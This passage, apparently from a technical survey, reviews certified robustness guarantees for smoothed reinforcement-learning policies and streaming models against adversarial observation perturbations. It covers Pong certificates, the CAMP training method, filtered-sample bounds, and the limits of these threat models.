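| 100 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.04 |

The guarantee falls to 50% after 164 steps, or about 11 seconds of Pong at 15 decisions a second. Keeping the guarantee at 0.61 for 400 steps would require twice as much noise, which usually makes the policy play worse.

Kumar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps, but not for the full game to 21 points. They explain that the proof allows for a game in which any perturbation can affect all later rewards. In Pong, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one point to the next, so an early perturbation has little effect on the rest of the game. A certificate that used this could be much stronger, but it would need a proof of how little one point affects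 the next.

### Certified and observed returns

To certify an average return, the defender plays many episodes with noise and records how often the return reaches each threshold. The defender then applies the bound at every threshold and adds up the results. Suppose a policy earns at least 1 point in 90% of episodes and 2 points in 60%, for an average of 1.5. With $B=\sigma$, the bound guarantees probabilities of at least 0.61 and 0.23, which add up to a certified average of 0.84.

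The probabilities are estimates. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard method for estimating them at all thresholds together subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from each probability. So even a policy that never failed in those episodes would have a guarantee of only 50% at $B=2.2\sigma$.

Kumar and colleagues ran tests on one-point Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Mountain Car. The attacker could alter each frame only when it first arrived, and the change stayed in the frame stack. Pong and Freeway, the two Atari games, repeated some of the player's actions at random. Without this randomness, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, so false observations would have no effect on it.

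They also attacked ordinary policies without noise. Their attack used its budget only at steps where it could force an action with a much lower Q-value, and stopped altering an observation as soon as the action changed. In Pong and CartPole, the undefended policies scored less under this attack than the smoothed policies were guaranteed to score under any attack with the same budget. This result is meaningful, but it compares a proven bound with the score of an undefended policy.

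The smoothed policies did far better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. One possible reason is that the attacker averaged the victim's Q-values over 128 random draws of noise, while the victim acts on a single draw that the attacker cannot predict. The researchers could not tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic for these games or the attack too weak. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, found a similar gap and explain that their attacks start using the budget at the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging steps. The true worst case lies between the certificate and the strongest attack found. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning would be the obvious way to narrow the gap, but neither team did so.

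### How small the certified perturbations are

The budgets in these certificates are hard to compare with those of earlier attacks, which usually limit the change to each pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of $84\epsilon$. If every frame is changed this way for 100 frames, the perturbation as a whole has a length of $840\epsilon$.

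The noise in Wang and colleagues' Atari tests had a $\sigma$ of 0.05 or 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table uses a $\sigma$ of 0.1 and a success rate of 90% without an attack.

| Attack | Total length | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 per pixel, 100 frames (PA-AD's limit in Pong) | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 per pixel, 100 frames (Huang and colleagues) | 0.84 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.01 per pixel, 100 frames (a universal perturbation) | 8.4 | Below 0.001 |
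| One pixel from black to white, in one frame | 1 | Below 0.001 |

The certificate can rule out serious damage only from the first of these attacks, and even then it guarantees that the policy will succeed in only about a third of episodes. An attack may still fail when the guarantee against it is low. Turning one pixel white, for example, would probably do nothing to most smoothed policies.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

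Wang and colleagues kept the policy-smoothing certificate but changed how the policy learns. Ordinary training for smoothing only adds noise to the observations. Their method, CAMP, also widens the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, so that noise or an attack is less likely to reverse their order. Widening the gap directly inflated the Q-values and made training unstable. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the usual way, and the policy learns to imitate that network's choices while widening the gap.

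CAMP improved the certified return in all five environments. In CartPole with five-frame observations, it doubled the certified return at $\sigma=0.4$ for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, but the gains in Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks. The evidence about the mechanism is weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues report that CAMP raised the smallest gap between the two Q-values in CartPole, but it still never exceeded about 0.0002.

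A certificate also applies only to the policy that adds the noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes per-action certificates for agents that must navigate without colliding. With no attack, adding the noise cut the success rate to about 65%, so the deployed policies don't add it and have no certificate. The researchers treated the certificates as a check on how smoothly the policies respond.

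Khilji and colleagues examine systems that discard some of their noisy samples, for example because a safety filter rejects them. Suppose the filter rejects nine samples in ten, and 90% of the remaining samples give the same answer. Putting $p=0.9$ into the smoothing formula would be a mistake, because only 9% of all samples both passed the filter and gave that answer. In a published image classifier that used such a calculation, Khilji and colleagues confirmed that the label changed inside the supposedly safe radius for 12 of 128 selected images.

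Their own certificate for episodes covers attacks on a controller's proposed actions, and the analysis includes the filter. They tested it on a simulated navigation task with three controllers, each with two settings. The certified probability of avoiding all safety penalties stayed above 50% for total shifts of up to 0.02. The certificate does not cover false observations or guarantee that the robot reaches its goal.

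Their theorem also shows a disadvantage of averaging over many noisy copies at each step, as smoothed classifiers do. If a controller draws $N$ independent samples per step and the attacker shifts them all, the attacker's effective budget grows by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Drawing a hundred samples would therefore weaken the guarantee as much as a tenfold increase in the attacker's budget.

### Certificates for a sliding window

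Some models never need to remember more than the last few inputs. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, found a certificate for them that does not weaken with the length of the stream. The model adds Gaussian noise to each input and bases each prediction on the latest $w$ inputs. If the average length of the perturbations is at most $\epsilon$, the model's average accuracy falls by no more than

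$$w\,\psi(\epsilon),\qquad \psi(\epsilon)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

Here $\psi(\epsilon)$ is the most that a shift of length $\epsilon$ can change the probability of any event. Each input appears in at most $w$ windows, so it can affect at most $w$ predictions. Adding up these effects and dividing by the length of the stream gives the bound. Concentrating the budget on a few inputs doesn't help the attacker in the worst case, because $\psi$ rises more slowly as the shift gets longer.

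With an average perturbation of $0.1\sigma$, $\psi$ is about 0.04, so a model with a window of two inputs loses at most 8 percentage points of accuracy, regardless of the stream's length. With a window of four, the bound is 16 points, and with a window of 25 it is almost useless. The bound holds even if the attacker can alter the same input differently in each window, as FGSM does when it rewrites a frame stack, provided that the average perturbation includes every altered copy.

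The experiments used recordings of spoken digits and motion-sensor data from people walking, sitting or lying down, and tested the certificates with a greedy attack. At each step, the attack calculates how much unspent budget has accumulated, tries perturbations of increasing size on the newest input, and uses the smallest that causes an error. If none does, it leaves the input unchanged and saves the budget.

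The smoothed models stayed above their certified accuracy, as the proof requires. However, the attack is a weak test of how close to that bound their accuracy could fall, because it never alters an input to prepare for a later error, which was the only way to succeed in the earlier frame-stack example.

The proof of this certificate assumes that a wrong prediction does not change later inputs. That is reasonable for a speech recogniser, but not for a policy whose actions affect what it observes next. Even a DQN with a stack of four frames, which soon forgets false images, will see different images from then on if an attack makes it steer a car off the road.

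### Attacks outside the certificates

The proofs for smoothed policies assume that the attacker does not know the noise in advance, so the guarantee would not hold against an attacker who can predict the victim's random-number generator. The success rate $p$ comes from test episodes, usually in a simulator. If the real environment differs, the policy may do worse than its certificate even without an attack.

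Large physical changes far exceed the budgets. Turning a 10-by-10 patch of pixels from black to white in a single frame creates a perturbation of length 10, which is 100 times the larger $\sigma$ in the Atari tests. The threat model doesn't cover an icy road or a heavier load on a robot, because these change what happens after an action and not just what the policy observes.

The threat model also excludes hostile opponents. KataGo's observations of the board are accurate when it loses to the ring attack, so the perturbation is zero. A certificate against false observations guarantees only that KataGo will play about as well as it would with accurate ones, which doesn't prevent this loss.
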